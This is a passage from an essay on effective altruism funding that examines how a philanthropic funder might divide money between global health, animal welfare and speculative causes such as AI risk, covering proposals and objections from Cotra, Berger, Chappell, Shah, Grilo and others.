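In a comment on Barnes's post, Greenblatt wrote that people who compare causes differ mainly in "how far down the crazy train" they go, not, as Barnes had suggested, in whether they count only current generations. Cotra had used the same image in 2021, with each stop a stranger conclusion that seems to follow from the one before. In her account, near-termists get off before the argument that existential risk outweighs everything else, while longtermists stay on, though she warned that there may be further stops. Greenblatt added that a person-affecting view might itself result from where someone gets off.

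Berger said something similar in the 80,000 Hours interview: much more of the disagreement was about how to reason under uncertainty than about values, and it was a matter of degree. He preferred what Karnofsky had called cluster thinking, in which a person weighs several rough arguments, rules of thumb and outside opinions instead of multiplying through one long chain of assumptions. Nick Laing, who works mainly on global health, told Chappell that he cared about future people and liked longtermism as a concept, but he doubted that anyone could predictably improve the long-term future, especially through AI. All of this is testimony from a handful of people in one movement. Nobody has surveyed donors to see whether their choices depend more on moral views or on tolerance for speculation.

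Cotra said that the near-termist side of Open Philanthropy used quantitative estimates far more than the longtermist side. The near-termists could go through hundreds of possible causes and work out how many lives each would improve per dollar, she said, whereas the longtermists had talked themselves into fields where perhaps ten people worked. She described the near-termists as trying to be the best utilitarian economists they could be, and the longtermists as trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers. On that description, separate budgets would let an organisation bet on both kinds of skill.

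Open Philanthropy came close to naming a portfolio after this difference. In its survey on replacing the term "near-termism", "evident impact" was the third most popular option. Berger thought the phrase captured something true about feedback and learning, but he saw concreteness as a nice feature of the work, not its purpose.

Chappell has made the most developed proposal for redrawing the categories along these lines. He would replace the moral buckets with three others: pure suffering reduction, which would include animal welfare; reliable growth in humanity's capacities, which would include global health; and high-impact long shots, which would include AI risk. Bed nets would belong in the second bucket because healthier people can do more for later generations. He therefore justifies global health partly by its effects on the future, so donors would not have to ignore future generations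 to support it. Elder care and anaesthesia for fetuses do little for humanity's later capacities, so they would move to the suffering bucket and compete with animal welfare.

How much each bucket receives would depend on how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value for speculative work, and on whether improving human lives, including all the later effects, is worth more than reducing suffering directly. Chappell considers both questions largely factual and much more open than whether to care about animals or future people.

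Chappell called the scheme conservative in practice, but Rohin Shah disagreed. Shah argued that a funder trying to increase capacity would probably stop selecting recipients for their extreme poverty, spend more on education, and either stop focusing on infant deaths or start paying to raise birth rates. Chappell answered that aid to poor countries would still do well because saving lives is so much cheaper there, and that even substantial changes would be modest compared with a proposal to give all the health money to animals.

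Vasco Grilo's objection matters more for AI. He doubted that the charities that do most for health would also do most for humanity's capacities, and the first alternative he listed was AI governance and coordination. If he is right, AI work could take money from the capacities bucket, which Chappell designed to protect global health. Someone who put $40 into long shots, $40 into capacities and $20 into suffering might again spend between $40 and $80 on AI.

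Titotal's simpler suggestion was to keep the familiar causes and split each into "grounded" and "speculative" work. Bed nets would be grounded and charter cities speculative. Likewise, pandemic prevention would be grounded and defence against a malevolent, hyper-powerful AI speculative. But much of the work on AI risk now falls between the two. Researchers can test within months whether a method makes today's systems more honest, but whether it will still work on a system far more capable than any person is as speculative as ever. A funder that divides its money by quality of evidence would have to move AI projects between budgets as the field develops, and might end up arguing about the boundary as much as it used to argue about population ethics.

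The word "speculative" also conflates two doubts. One donor may think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, while another may think it is quite likely but doubt that any particular grant will prevent it. "Long shot" describes only the second donor's worry. Evidence that such grants succeed should make the second donor more willing to fund AI work, but the first would need evidence about the danger itself.

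How much speculation people accept also doesn't determine what they should fund, because those who accept a lot may still disagree about whom they are trying to help. Someone who cares only about those alive today could fund cryonics, while someone who counts every future mind could fund research on the welfare of digital minds. In the example, both would compete for the same $55. Animals would lose their reserved $20, and hen campaigns might get all of the $45 for well-evidenced work or none of it, depending on how much whoever allocates it thinks a hen matters. Removing the moral buckets only moves that judgement from the donors who set the budget to the staff who spend it.

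Greenblatt had no settled opinion on whether "global catastrophic risks" should replace "longtermism", but he did not want people to forget that "the future might be totally insane". The new label could have that effect, because if the cause is preventing disasters, it is no one's job to consider how radically the world might change without one.

### Letting donors decide

A funder that gives other people's money can leave much of this to the donors. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that working in many causes would let Open Philanthropy offer useful information to more donors. A commenter called huw suggested that the worldview framework was probably intended partly to give donors neat buckets to choose from. huw thought coherence might not matter much, because it was better to attract donors with incoherent beliefs than to turn them away. Chappell did not object to offering donors recommendations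 within causes he considered second-best, but giving donors options does not answer his question of how an uncertain funder should spend its own money wisely.

Coefficient Giving's funds, which outside donors can join one at a time, come closest to this design. Some donors to its AI fund may be thinking of their grandchildren and others of people in the year 3000, but they don't have to agree on a common philosophy, so the arrangement does well on Jason's test. When Coefficient Giving announced the change in November 2025, it said it was comfortable that its partners' choices might divide money between the funds somewhat differently than it thought best.

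The design gives up having someone whose job is to compare causes. A donor with $10 is unlikely to read four cost-effectiveness models before choosing a fund, and may pick AI because it was in the news that week. Animals and future generations cannot donate, so their funding depends on how many donors care about them. In the example, two of the ten donors care most about animals. If both stopped giving, the animal budget would fall to zero, whereas a funder with a reserved bucket would still spend $20.

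Good Ventures also still has to divide its own money, and how it does so affects what other donors' choices achieve. Suppose it thinks nets should get $40 in total, and an outside donor gives them $10. If Good Ventures then gives nets $30 instead of $40 and sends the other $10 to AI, the outside donor has in effect paid for AI work. A donor's choice between funds has its full effect only if the largest funder doesn't adjust its own giving to offset what others give, even when some funds then receive more than it thinks they should.
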